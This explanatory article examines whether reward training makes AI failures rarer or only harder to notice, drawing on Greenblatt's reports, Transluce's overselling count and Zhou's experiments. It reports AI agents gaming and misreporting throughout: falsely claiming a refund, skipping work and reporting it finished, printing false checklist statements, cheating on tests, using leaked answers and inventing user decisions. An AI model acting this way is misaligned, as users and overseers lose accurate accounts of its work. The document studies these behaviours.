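# How reward training can hide an AI model's failures without changing how often it fails

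## Reward training, failures and the people who check for them

Reward training is the stage of building an AI model in which developers adjust it to produce more outputs that score well with a grader. The grader may be a person, another model or a program. This stage is a large part of what turns a system that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or acts on someone's behalf. A well-known fault of these assistants is that some of their work looks finished and confident but fails when somebody uses it.

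*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of simulated customer-service runs, gives the example of an airline's AI service agent. At the end of a chat, the agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of a refund. The customer was also a program, so nobody lost any money.

No refund went through in that exchange, so the task failed. The message also gave no sign of the failure, because a customer whose refund had gone through would have read much the same words.

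The agent could have failed openly by writing that it was unable to issue the refund and passing the customer to a human colleague. The customer still wouldn't have the money, but would know to keep asking. A model's statement that its own attempt failed is a failure disclosure. The message about the $686 is a false success, which is a failed task that the model reports as completed. An agent that was better at handling refunds would not have failed, while checking the database would only have revealed the failure. Much of the argument about why AI work disappoints is about whether training has changed how often models fail or how often people find out.

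### From predicting text to earning a reward

Training begins with pre-training, in which nobody grades whole answers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe how developers run a model through billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and a mistake is a poor guess at the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

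Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a base version of the model Llama 3.1 gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with Jeb Bush, an executive order, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a model that has been through the later stages of training, answers the same prompt in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the right name and differ mostly in how the answer looks, but most readers would trust Tülu 3's far more.

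OpenAI established the classic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first train the base model further on well-written questions and answers, so that it responds in the format of an assistant. Next they have people compare alternative answers to a prompt and mark the better one, and they use these preferences to train a reward model that gives any answer a single score. Finally the assistant writes a batch of answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The score applies to the answer as a whole and doesn't show why one answer was better than another.

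Such a score can diverge from actual correctness at more than one step. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the score it gets from a reward model that imitates such judgements. RLHF directly optimises only the score. Hurried people take shortcuts, and earlier research cited in the paper found that they overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that learns from their choices learns these shortcuts too.

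Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that dates from the autumn of 2024, replaces the human judgement with a program that checks the model's answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) writes the reward as a function $r(p, y)$ of a prompt $p$ and an answer $y$. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it does not. The program might run code that the model wrote, or compare a final number with the known solution. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers preferred RLVR to RLHF because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in their training data. They therefore didn't need a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the training signal.

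RLHF and RLVR therefore differ in what information the grader uses. Suppose developers trained the airline agent with RLHF, on ratings of the chat alone. A rater would see a courteous message saying the refund was complete and have no reason to mark it down, and a reward model that imitates the rater would score it similarly. Under RLVR, a program that checks whether the database contains what it should would give the same message a zero. But because the program reads only the database, it would also give a zero to a message that admitted the failure. Unless the developers add a separate reward for candour, the check doesn't favour either wording. Lambert describes current practice as a combination of both methods, so a finished model's habit of sounding sure of itself could have come from either.

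### Counting failures, and counting the ones that somebody notices

The evaluator is the person, AI judge or test that assesses an output, in training or in use. As a made-up example, suppose a model produces 100 outputs and an evaluator approves or rejects each one.

| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Output is wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
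| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The failure rate, $f$, is the share of outputs that are wrong or incomplete, whether or not anyone notices. In the table, it is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of failed outputs that the evaluator recognises as failed, which is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The false alarm rate, $a$, is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator wrongly rejects, which is 7 out of 70, or 10%. We need this third rate because an evaluator who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate but be useless. The "false positive rate" that Wen and colleagues report is the share of wrong outputs that people take to be right. It equals $1 - d$, or 40% in the table, and is different from $a$.

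The refund message is one of the 12 wrong outputs that were approved. Those 12 are 16% of the 75 approved outputs, and they are the failures that reach users.

A failure rate depends on the model and the tasks, while a detection rate also depends on the evaluator. Given the same model and the same refund message, a customer who reads the message will miss the failure, and a clerk who opens the database will find it. A model's detection rate therefore means little unless we know who was looking, for how long and with what access.

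An approval count does not show why it changed. Suppose that after a round of training the evaluator in the table approves 84 outputs, up from 75. The failure rate might have fallen from 30% to 12% while the evaluator stayed as accurate as before. Or the failure rate might have stayed at 30% while the detection rate dropped from 60% to 30%. Either change would raise approvals to 84, but the model produces more correct work only in the first case.

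Measuring even $f$ requires a reliable standard for what counts as a failure. Advani's airline runs come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the airline tasks are scored on the final state of the database and on whether the agent communicated what it had to. This is stricter than relying on a reader's impression, but such scoring can still miss failures. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that some tasks in the original version of the benchmark needed no change to the database and had no check on the reply, so an agent that did nothing would pass. Flaws like this make the measured failure rate lower than the real one.

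Failures also cluster in particular kinds of tasks. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current models "jagged" because the same systems answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. The competence boundary, the region of tasks where a model stops succeeding reliably, therefore doesn't match what a person would find difficult. It also moves as models improve. Bengio and colleagues write that by early 2026 coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before.

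Detection probably matters most near that boundary, where right and wrong outputs are mixed and someone has to check each one. Well inside the boundary, there are few errors to catch. Far outside it, nearly every output is wrong, and an evaluator who knows this can reject them all without reading them.

### What a rough surface used to give away

People have long judged written work by its surface, with some justification, because good prose took time and usually some grasp of the subject. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research done with AI agents, says that a rough draft of a scientific manuscript gave hints about the effort behind it, and that polish at least suggested the author had spent time on the presentation. A hedge such as "if I remember rightly" marked the sentence that needed checking. Abstention (declining to answer, or saying that one does not know)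 led the reader to look elsewhere. These signs were unreliable, but readers could use them without redoing the work.

One such sign is complex writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 2.1 million preprints from three archives, up to June 2024, and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify those probably written with AI help. For preprints since 2023, they compared the complexity of the writing, measured by sentence and word length, with whether the paper reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI help, but a worse chance in papers written with it. They found the same pattern in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference.

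The study does not establish that AI use caused the reversal, and its data predate the more advanced reasoning models. It also does not show that polish fooled the referees, because it used their verdicts as the measure of quality. Among the AI-assisted papers, they tended to rate the more elaborately written ones lower. The change instead hurts readers with less time than a referee, who used to get a rough idea of quality from the prose and now get a misleading one. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) summarises research on processing fluency, which finds that people judge text that is easier to process as more credible and of higher quality, regardless of its content.

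Work is uniformly polished when its appearance no longer varies with its correctness. This is different from high average confidence, though the two are easy to confuse. A model that writes "certainly" whenever it is right and "almost certainly" whenever it is wrong sounds much too sure of its errors, but a reader who noticed the pattern could catch every one. If a model instead writes "70% sure" under every answer and is right 70% of the time, its average confidence is correct, but a reader can't use its wording to find the 30% of answers that are wrong.

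Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and discrimination is the degree to which its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both for people who read models' explanations, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their experiments, with GPT-3.5 and other models of that period, longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Harsha and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence that models stated averaged 94% and stayed near the maximum whatever the quality of their explanations.

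In practice, right and wrong answers can differ slightly in how confident they sound. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged without being prompted to in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A reader who rejected every hedged answer and approved the rest would thus have a detection rate of about 25% and a false alarm rate of about 11%. The usual summary measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. It was 0.56, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Some questions left out information the model needed to know what they referred to. Out of 471 attempts to answer these questions, only 27 named an assumption or pointed out the gap before answering.

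There are three possible explanations for impressive work that fails in use. One is capability shortfall, where the model fails because it cannot do the task, even when it tries. Another is learned performativity, where training taught the model to appear successful instead of succeeding. On the third, the detectability view, reward training changes which failures people see, mainly by lowering the detection rate at the competence boundary, and need not change the failure rate there. The message about the $686 fits all three explanations, because it is a single output that was wrong and looked right, and neither $f$ nor $d$ can be determined from a single output.

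## Inability and learned appearance as rival explanations

People disagree about whether AI agents behave as they do because they lack ability or because they have learned to look successful, but they largely agree about what the behaviour is. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described his trouble with such agents in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. "Misaligned" means that a model's behaviour serves some end other than the one its developers and users intended. Greenblatt thinks training taught the models to look successful. Some people who replied had seen much the same behaviour, but thought lack of ability explained part of it or would become the bigger worry.

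Both explanations depend on the idea of a model "trying", which here means taking the steps that would complete the task, such as attempting the difficult parts, running the tests and reading the results. Trying in this sense doesn't have to imply any inner effort.

### The case for capability shortfall

A model that can't do a task may also be unable to judge whether the work is complete, and so report success. For example, an agent that misreads a request will do the wrong thing, check the result against the same misreading, and report that everything is done. This can happen even if training never favoured the appearance of success.

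The assured tone of the failures needs no special explanation either, because a model can become fluent without being rewarded for approval. Grammar and tone appear in almost every pre-training document, while a particular fact may appear in only a few, so the model learns grammar and tone much more thoroughly. The base version of Llama 3.1 drifted off topic in fluent English. After pre-training, developers train the model on example answers before any grader scores its work. Most examples that announce a finished job were presumably written after the job was done. A model that imitates them will announce that it has finished whether or not it has.

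Machine translation went through something similar in the 2010s. Older statistical systems assembled translations from short phrases, and their failures were often visibly garbled. The neural networks that replaced them wrote smoother sentences, including some that read naturally but meant something different from the original. A reader who knew only the target language couldn't see the mistake. Developers trained these networks mainly to reproduce existing human translations, so pressure to please readers played little part. Errors can therefore become harder to notice as a side effect of better language modelling. We can't tell from this history how much reward training has added since, because today's assistants have had both better language modelling and reward training.

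Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, distinguished lack of effort from lack of ability in a reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong. He was considering plans to have AI systems take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. One danger is that the AI doesn't try very hard because other motivations, such as appearing to succeed, interfere. The other is that it tries hard but makes "innocent" mistakes because it isn't good enough at difficult alignment problems.

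Wei Dai suggested that the innocent mistakes might be the more serious of these dangers because they are less visible. Poor effort shows up even on fairly easy tasks, where people can tell that something is wrong. He thinks users already notice it and that it contributes to public hostility towards AI. If developers fixed it, the AIs would seem well aligned in everything people could readily check. They might still be unable to solve the hard problems reliably, and produce solutions that looked good both to people and to the AIs themselves. Their good behaviour elsewhere would give everyone a reason to trust those solutions.

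Wei Dai's argument is about danger, and he doesn't use it to claim that today's failures are mostly innocent. He sees the problems users complain about as signs of poor effort. His argument adds to the case for capability shortfall because an honest model could produce work that looks right but is wrong, without any of the evasive behaviour Greenblatt describes, so removing the evasiveness would not make the work sound.

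### The case for learned performativity

Greenblatt calls the behaviour he sees "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He guesses that the models have a jumble of habits that did well in training, aided by something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think they are sabotaging anything or following a single clear goal.

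Most of Greenblatt's evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. He found that on large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. Its closing reports tended to list everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and to leave out or play down what it hadn't. He once asked it to reproduce a research paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that run from B to A. It skipped substantial parts without noting the omissions. Another time, he had an AI set up some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI reported that the task was done.

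Any of these could be a lapse. Greenblatt argues that the problem is more systematic, based on which parts the models skipped and what happened when he tried to stop them. They typically skipped the harder parts, where it was also difficult for a program to check completion. When an AI reviewer pointed out that something was missing, the model often answered that it was leaving this for future work, or that it was short of time, although there was no time limit. It was much more responsive when a human user merely hinted that something needed doing.

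He also tried written instructions to work thoroughly, then a checklist to follow before stopping. Finally, he set up the software so that the model could stop only after printing a set statement that it had gone through the entire checklist. Sometimes it printed the statement without having done so. Lack of skill could explain the unfinished checklist, but it is a less natural explanation of the false statement, because a model that can't complete a step can still avoid claiming that it did. To explain the statement by lack of skill, we must also assume that the model had lost track of which steps it had completed, which is possible in a session of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

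Greenblatt's most detailed example is a refactoring job, which means reorganising existing code. He wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a program written mostly in ordinary Python, with some threading, to asynchronous ("async") code, which can start a slow operation and do other work while it waits. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model first wrote a plan that set out the changes, included testing, and made it fairly clear that the whole program was to work this way.

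The model then wrote async versions of most of the functions, but left the program using the old ones by default. It added none of the interruption points and did no testing. The existing tests still passed, because they ran the old code. In its report, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

When Greenblatt tried the program, it didn't work. He asked the model how various things worked, and its answers didn't mention the missing pieces. He had to ask whether it had carried out the conversion before it answered that it had not. He then told it explicitly to remove the old versions and make everything use the new ones. It did this incompletely and again reported nothing missing, and he had to prompt it several more times to check its work.

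In Greenblatt's interpretation, training had discouraged the model from finishing the job honestly. The old tests called the old functions, so finishing meant changing the tests or letting them fail. Developers penalise models for tampering with tests, since that is a common way to cheat, and models also lose reward when tests fail. Moving the tests over to the new code would also have made any faults in it easier to see. A simpler explanation is that converting a whole program is difficult, and that the model did the mechanical part but went wrong on the rest. Greenblatt himself presents the episode as a mixture of alignment and capability problems.

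### Why training might favour the appearance

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reward training. Suppose an assignment has five parts, and the grader can easily test only four of them. A model that attempts the fifth might lose reward for producing something visibly broken, while one that skips it and writes a tidy account of the other four might lose nothing. Over many such assignments, training would make models more likely to skip parts without saying so. Greenblatt suspects that this happened, and that pressure to finish early made it worse. Developers may have penalised long outputs, or run the models in software that cut them off when they exceeded their context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once.

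Ronny Fernandez summarized the argument in a notice that featured Greenblatt's post on LessWrong. Training can favour one strategy over another only as far as the grader can tell their outputs apart. On hard-to-check tasks, graders can't distinguish looking successful from being successful, so they reward both equally. Because looking successful is in some sense easier, training will produce models that aim for it. These models will do well on easy-to-check tasks, where they can look successful only by succeeding, and much worse on hard-to-check ones.

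The learned-appearance explanation requires the appearance of good work to be "cheaper" than honest work. If the two strategies earned the same reward, training would not favour either, and a model that began by doing honest work could continue. Something has to make honest work earn less reward, such as a penalty on length or the risk of failing visibly. Greenblatt suggests factors like these, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's training contained them. The explanation therefore infers that the behaviour was rewarded in training because it looks as if it would have been.

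There is some evidence that reward can have this effect. In a reply to Greenblatt's post, a researcher described a word game he had designed for training, in which the model links pairs of words that occur together in common phrases. The grader is a trained reward model, and the model can trick it by insisting that its phrases are common when they aren't. Models trained on the game learned to do this, and they usually didn't mention the trick in their written reasoning. The game shows that a model can learn to persuade if its grader is open to persuasion. Because the designer built in that weakness, the result can't tell us how often the training of commercial models has a similar flaw.

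Greenblatt also forecast how future models would behave on tasks as hard for them, and as hard to check, as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and a quick look by a human doesn't help much.

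He expects this split because customers push companies to fix the faults they can see. Fernandez likewise argues that there is little market pressure where users can't identify what is wrong. But he adds that if a better model made all his apps more pleasant to use, he would probably notice, even if he couldn't point to anything in particular.

Fernandez and Wei Dai disagree about where poor effort appears. Wei Dai regards it as the visible problem, because it spills over into easy tasks. Fernandez thinks it occurs on tasks where users can't make a specific complaint. Both could be right at different times. Companies might remove poor effort from the tasks that people check and leave it elsewhere. Models would then seem honest and sometimes fail at difficult work, which is what Wei Dai expects from innocent mistakes.

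### How much one user's experience can show

Greenblatt acknowledges limits to his evidence. He often gives models tasks that are very difficult or hard to check and that differ from ordinary software work. He also runs them for long periods without supervision, using a program that divides a large project among many agents. He expects the problems to be much less common when a programmer works closely with a model on typical code. He also drew on other people's impressions, particularly those of people outside the AI companies.

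He also concedes that for many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. For instance, when a task has complicated constraints, the models often relax them and solve an easier problem that is no use to anyone. He suspects that they partly fail to understand the constraints and partly fail to check, because they might have got away with this in training. He attributes their reluctance to test a whole program from end to end both to a learned avoidance of failing tests and to poor judgement about testing.

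Other users recognised the pattern in the LessWrong discussion. One reported that Opus 4.6 would partly move a program over to a new function and declare the job complete while most of the program still used the old one. This user had never seen it finish a job that involved more than about a hundred places in the code. Another reply quoted Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, on writing a paper with Claude. He asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three sources of error. Claude dropped one of them because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it look smoother. These replies are evidence that Greenblatt is not alone, but not of how common his experience is, because people with similar stories are more likely to reply to a post like his.

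Greenblatt also wrote that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest. One commenter objected that this confuses one person's repeated behavior with the same behavior across many people. Someone who makes the same misleading claim a hundred times is dishonest, but a manager wouldn't call a hundred junior programmers dishonest for each making the same beginner's mistake. A model that starts each session with no memory of the last is arguably closer to the hundred programmers. Greenblatt's examples of repeated evasion within a single session are harder to explain this way.

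Later in 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described a very different experience in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day and wasn't sure he had ever seen it cheat. He said much the same of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If anything, the models followed his written instructions too literally. Yet the evaluation organisation METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on METR's test tasks that it could not be given a meaningful score. A commenter answered that his experience was closer to Greenblatt's, and that models fairly regularly take illegitimate shortcuts in everyday coding. nostalgebraist replied that this was compatible with his argument, because he thinks the behaviour depends on context.

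Individual experience can't show how often this happens, and the research organisation Transluce has tried to count it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), inspired by Greenblatt's post, examined about 8,600 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. An AI judge checked each session for "overselling", where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supported. Transluce then used a second model to challenge every finding that the judge had marked as severe. Severe cases were blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

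The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and in 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. Each time, the agent attributed a specific choice to the user, and it saved these "decisions" in a file for other agents to rely on. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

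These rates are far lower than Greenblatt's account might suggest, but they don't contradict it, because he expected fewer problems in ordinary sessions and the figures leave out milder overselling. The study also doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Transluce excluded any case in which an accurate report would have required knowledge or ability that the agent plainly lacked. It counted false reports where the agent could have told the truth, for example by mentioning a failed test. Since the count leaves out honest misjudgements, it can't show what share of all false successes they make up. It also doesn't show why the agents misreported, or whether they could have done the underlying work.

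### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations do make predictions, which a user could in principle compare with experience.

| What changes | Capability shortfall | Learned performativity | What a user is likely to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task gets harder | More failures, because more of the task lies beyond the competence boundary | More failures, because looking successful becomes cheaper than succeeding | More work that claims to be complete and is not |
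| The task gets harder to check | About as many failures, but people miss more of them | More failures, because skipped work costs the model less | More problems that come to light late |
| The model gets more capable | Fewer failures on the old tasks, with the remainder on harder ones | Fewer failures where graders can check, but persistent and more convincing ones elsewhere | Old complaints fade and new ones appear on more ambitious work |

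On harder tasks, both explanations make almost the same prediction, that a model at the edge of its ability will fail more often. Greenblatt reports that misaligned behaviour is more common when he pushes models close to their limits, which is also where inability would lead to more honest errors. The two explanations may not be independent. A model that can easily do the whole job has little to gain from pretending, so a habit of pretending would mostly appear on tasks the model can't fully do.

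*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) gives an example of how the two explanations can combine. It studied coding agents whose users kept demanding a better score on a data file that contained the right answers, while a hidden file measured real performance. On a simple classification task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both began using the answers within ten rounds of such demands. This looks like pursuit of a visible score for its own sake, but a limit on ability could also have prompted the shortcut, because a user who keeps asking for improvement will eventually ask for more than honest methods can deliver.

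Tasks that are harder to check should distinguish the two explanations more clearly. If they are no harder to do, capability shortfall predicts the same failure rate $f$ and a lower detection rate $d$, while learned performativity predicts a lower $d$ and a higher $f$. But users see only the failures that are detected, and when work is hard to check, they see fewer failures or see them later. Difficulty also rarely stays the same in practice. For example, a long research project is harder both to do and to check than a small fix to a program. Only an experiment could vary one and hold the other fixed.

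Each explanation can also be extended to account for what the other predicts. Someone who favors inability can argue that developers get poor training feedback on hard-to-check work, so models learn less about how to do it and really are worse at it. Greenblatt observes that models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks, where a program can't check the result. A model that had never learned to do such work well might produce the same bland output.

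The predictions of learned performativity also depend on what exactly the model learned. nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from flexible pursuit of reward, and regards the behaviour in Greenblatt's post as reflexes. He argues that a model aiming to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge, should change course once the user makes it clear that padded reports are unwelcome. He finds it easy to get Opus to acknowledge the complaint but nearly impossible to get it to act on it. Greenblatt's own description of a jumble of habits is similar. But a reflex would respond to features that a task shares with the training tasks, whether or not anybody can check the work. If so, the model need not fail more often in use when its work is harder to check, which weakens the contrast in the table.

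Experience with more capable models is just as difficult to interpret, because people change what they ask for. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5. He credits most of the improvement to a context window of a million tokens, up from 200,000, because the model tended to end its work early as the window filled. This supports inability as an explanation in so far as the larger window removed much of the visible problem. But Greenblatt thinks the underlying habit had improved only moderately and now appeared later, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. He also saw much more blatant cheating from Opus 4.6, in well over half of attempts on some kinds of task. He had begun giving the models tasks that made cheating more likely around when Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't say how much of the increase was due to the model.

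Reports on later models have the same weakness. Greenblatt guessed from public documents that Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that he had not used, behaved somewhat, but not hugely, better. It still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own report on the next model, Opus 4.7, spends about ten pages on misbehaviour by Mythos Preview, and finds it similar in spirit to what Greenblatt described. In June 2026, Anthropic rated a later model, Mythos 5, as behaving about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. The rating covers behaviour in general, so overselling could have changed differently, but it shows no steady improvement from one model to the next.

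Anthropic has also claimed progress on the specific faults. One reply to Greenblatt noted that the announcement of Opus 4.7 listed improvements in many of the behaviours he had described. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), Anthropic says that the later Opus 5 is better at checking its own work. It advises developers to drop the checking instructions written for earlier models, because these now make the model check too much. Greenblatt had needed such checklists to get Opus 4.5 to finish anything large. Opus 5 may have become better at finding mistakes, or Anthropic may have started rewarding it for looking for them. A programmer who deletes the old instructions will see the same result in both cases.

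## The view that reward training changes which failures are seen

According to the detectability view, a model's failures and the difficulty of noticing them have separate causes. The model fails at tasks near the limit of its ability because it can't yet do them reliably, and reward training then makes those failures harder to notice.

On this view, if the same evaluator checks a model before and after reward training, on tasks near the limit of the model's competence, the detection rate $d$ falls but the failure rate $f$ does not necessarily fall.

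In the strong version of this view, $f$ at the boundary doesn't change, so any rise in approval there comes from failures that the evaluator no longer catches. In the moderate version, $f$ may fall too, but $d$ falls by more. This comparison uses tasks of matched difficulty, meaning that the later tasks are as far beyond the trained model's reliable range as the earlier ones were beyond the untrained model's.

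Learned performativity, by contrast, can raise $f$. A model that skips a step it could have completed adds a failure, whereas skipping a step it would have got wrong anyway leaves $f$ the same and only makes the failure harder to see. Greenblatt's unfinished refactoring job could be either case, because we don't know whether Opus 4.5 could have done the whole conversion.

Nobody seems to have defended the detectability view in exactly this form. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, comes close to the moderate version. He says that AI outputs seem to be getting better at looking good faster than at being good, especially where work is hard to check. But he is comparing successive models, which differ in much besides their reward training, and he suspects that the models also leave out work they could have done. Zhou (2026) comes close to the strong version in *More Convincing, Not More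 Correct*, concluding from experiments with AI judges that training made a model's errors more convincing without making the model more correct. Wen and colleagues reported much the same for human judges in 2024. The detectability view is a generalisation from these findings, which concern particular set-ups.

### How approval depends on failure and detection

A home-made model shows why training might have this effect. Suppose the reward is simply the evaluator's approval. The outputs that win approval are the right ones that the evaluator doesn't wrongly reject and the wrong ones that it doesn't catch. With $a$ as the false alarm rate, the approval rate is

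$$A = (1-f)(1-a) + f(1-d)$$

If training turns a few wrong outputs into right ones, each output's chance of approval rises from $1-d$ to $1-a$, a gain of $d-a$. So if $f$ falls by one percentage point, approval rises by $d-a$ points.

If $d$ instead falls by one point and the answers stay the same, only wrong outputs gain approval. They are a share $f$ of the total, so approval rises by $f$ points. The made-up figures below compare the two changes on easy tasks and at the boundary.

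| | $f$ | $d$ | $a$ | Rise in approval if $f$ falls by 1 point | Rise in approval if $d$ falls by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 5% | 80% | 5% | 0.75 points | 0.05 points |
| Boundary tasks | 60% | 50% | 5% | 0.45 points | 0.60 points |

On easy tasks, the model gains fifteen times as much approval from being right more often as from being caught less often. At the boundary, it gains a third more from being caught less often. In general, a lower detection rate earns more whenever $f$ is greater than $d-a$, that is, when failures are common and the evaluator isn't good at telling them from successes.

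If $d$ at the boundary falls from 50% to 20% while the failure rate $f$ stays at 60%, approval rises from 68% to 86% and rejections drop from 32% to 14%. Someone who counts rejections would think the model had improved a great deal, but wrong answers now make up 56% of what the evaluator approves, up from 44%. To reach 86% approval with $d$ still at 50%, the model would have to cut its failure rate from 60% to 20%, and then only about 12% of the approved answers would be wrong.

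The effect can also reinforce itself, because avoiding failures earns less reward as the evaluator misses more of them. Once $d$ has fallen to 20%, a one-point cut in $f$ raises approval by only 0.15 points, while a one-point cut in $d$ still raises it by 0.60 points.

Zhou starts from the same breakdown of approval, and one of his training runs illustrates the arithmetic. A small Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgements. Zhou had it answer without showing its working, which kept its accuracy low. To check its judgements, he kept a set of correct answers out of the training.

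On 1,319 test problems, approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's detection rate fell from 35% to 9%. Before training, $f$ was 0.79 and $d-a$ was 0.31, so lowering the detection rate raised approval about two and a half times as much as lowering the failure rate by the same amount. After training, $d-a$ was only 0.06, so the judge was barely more likely to approve a correct answer than a wrong one.

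To check whether the judge was responsible, Zhou ran the same training with a reward for matching the correct answer. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed.

Zhou also points out that this gap can't exceed the failure rate, since at worst the judge approves every wrong answer. When he let the models write out their working, accuracy was between 76% and 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. This fits the claim that hidden failures matter most where failures are common. However, the low accuracy in the main experiment came from a restriction on answer format. The model could solve most such problems when it was free to reason, so they weren't beyond its ability in the way that real boundary tasks are.

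### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table compares a one-point cut in $f$ with a one-point cut in $d$. Its most important omission is the amount of training each cut takes, which may differ greatly. If the cut in $d$ takes ten times as much training as the cut in $f$, the model will mostly become more accurate, even at the boundary.

Training a model to give right answers may take more than training it to give polished ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically how a model learns when it makes several attempts at a task and a grader marks each one. If no attempt is ever right, training has no success to reinforce and the model doesn't improve at that task. At the edge of what the model can do, right answers are rare, but any attempt can have a neater layout or a more confident ending. On the other hand, an assistant that already writes fluently may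 have little polish left to gain. Nobody has measured how much training each kind of improvement takes in a side-by-side comparison.

The made-up figures are also based on the assumption that evaluators catch fewer errors at the boundary but reject right answers no more often there. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found instead that AI evaluators rejected more of the right answers on hard problems, while the share of errors they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. The researchers had 15 models solve and check problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models as a group solved it.

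If $d$ stays at 80% at the boundary and $a$ stays at 5%, a one-point cut in $f$ gains 0.75 points and a one-point cut in $d$ gains 0.60, so better work is rewarded more. If $a$ rises to 25%, as it might on hard problems, the gains become 0.55 and 0.60, and lowering the detection rate is again rewarded slightly more. The argument therefore requires an evaluator who is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones at the boundary, either because they miss more errors or because they reject more right answers.

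A change in a model's habits can also affect several of the rates at once. For example, showing its working may lead a model to make fewer mistakes and make the remaining ones easier to find, while leaving out the hardest part of a job may make it fail more often and get caught less often. The formula doesn't predict which of these habits a model will learn first during training. It also assumes that evaluators don't adapt, although people who are repeatedly misled by confident answers may start to check them.

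### Rewarded concealment and neglect

Reward training can make a model's errors harder to detect when a weak evaluator rewards polish. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question, all of them wrong. One contains an obvious slip, another admits a doubt, and another is neat and confident. A hurried grader scores the neat, confident answer highest, and training makes answers like it more likely. After many such questions, the model's wrong answers look neater and more confident, but it still can't answer the questions correctly.

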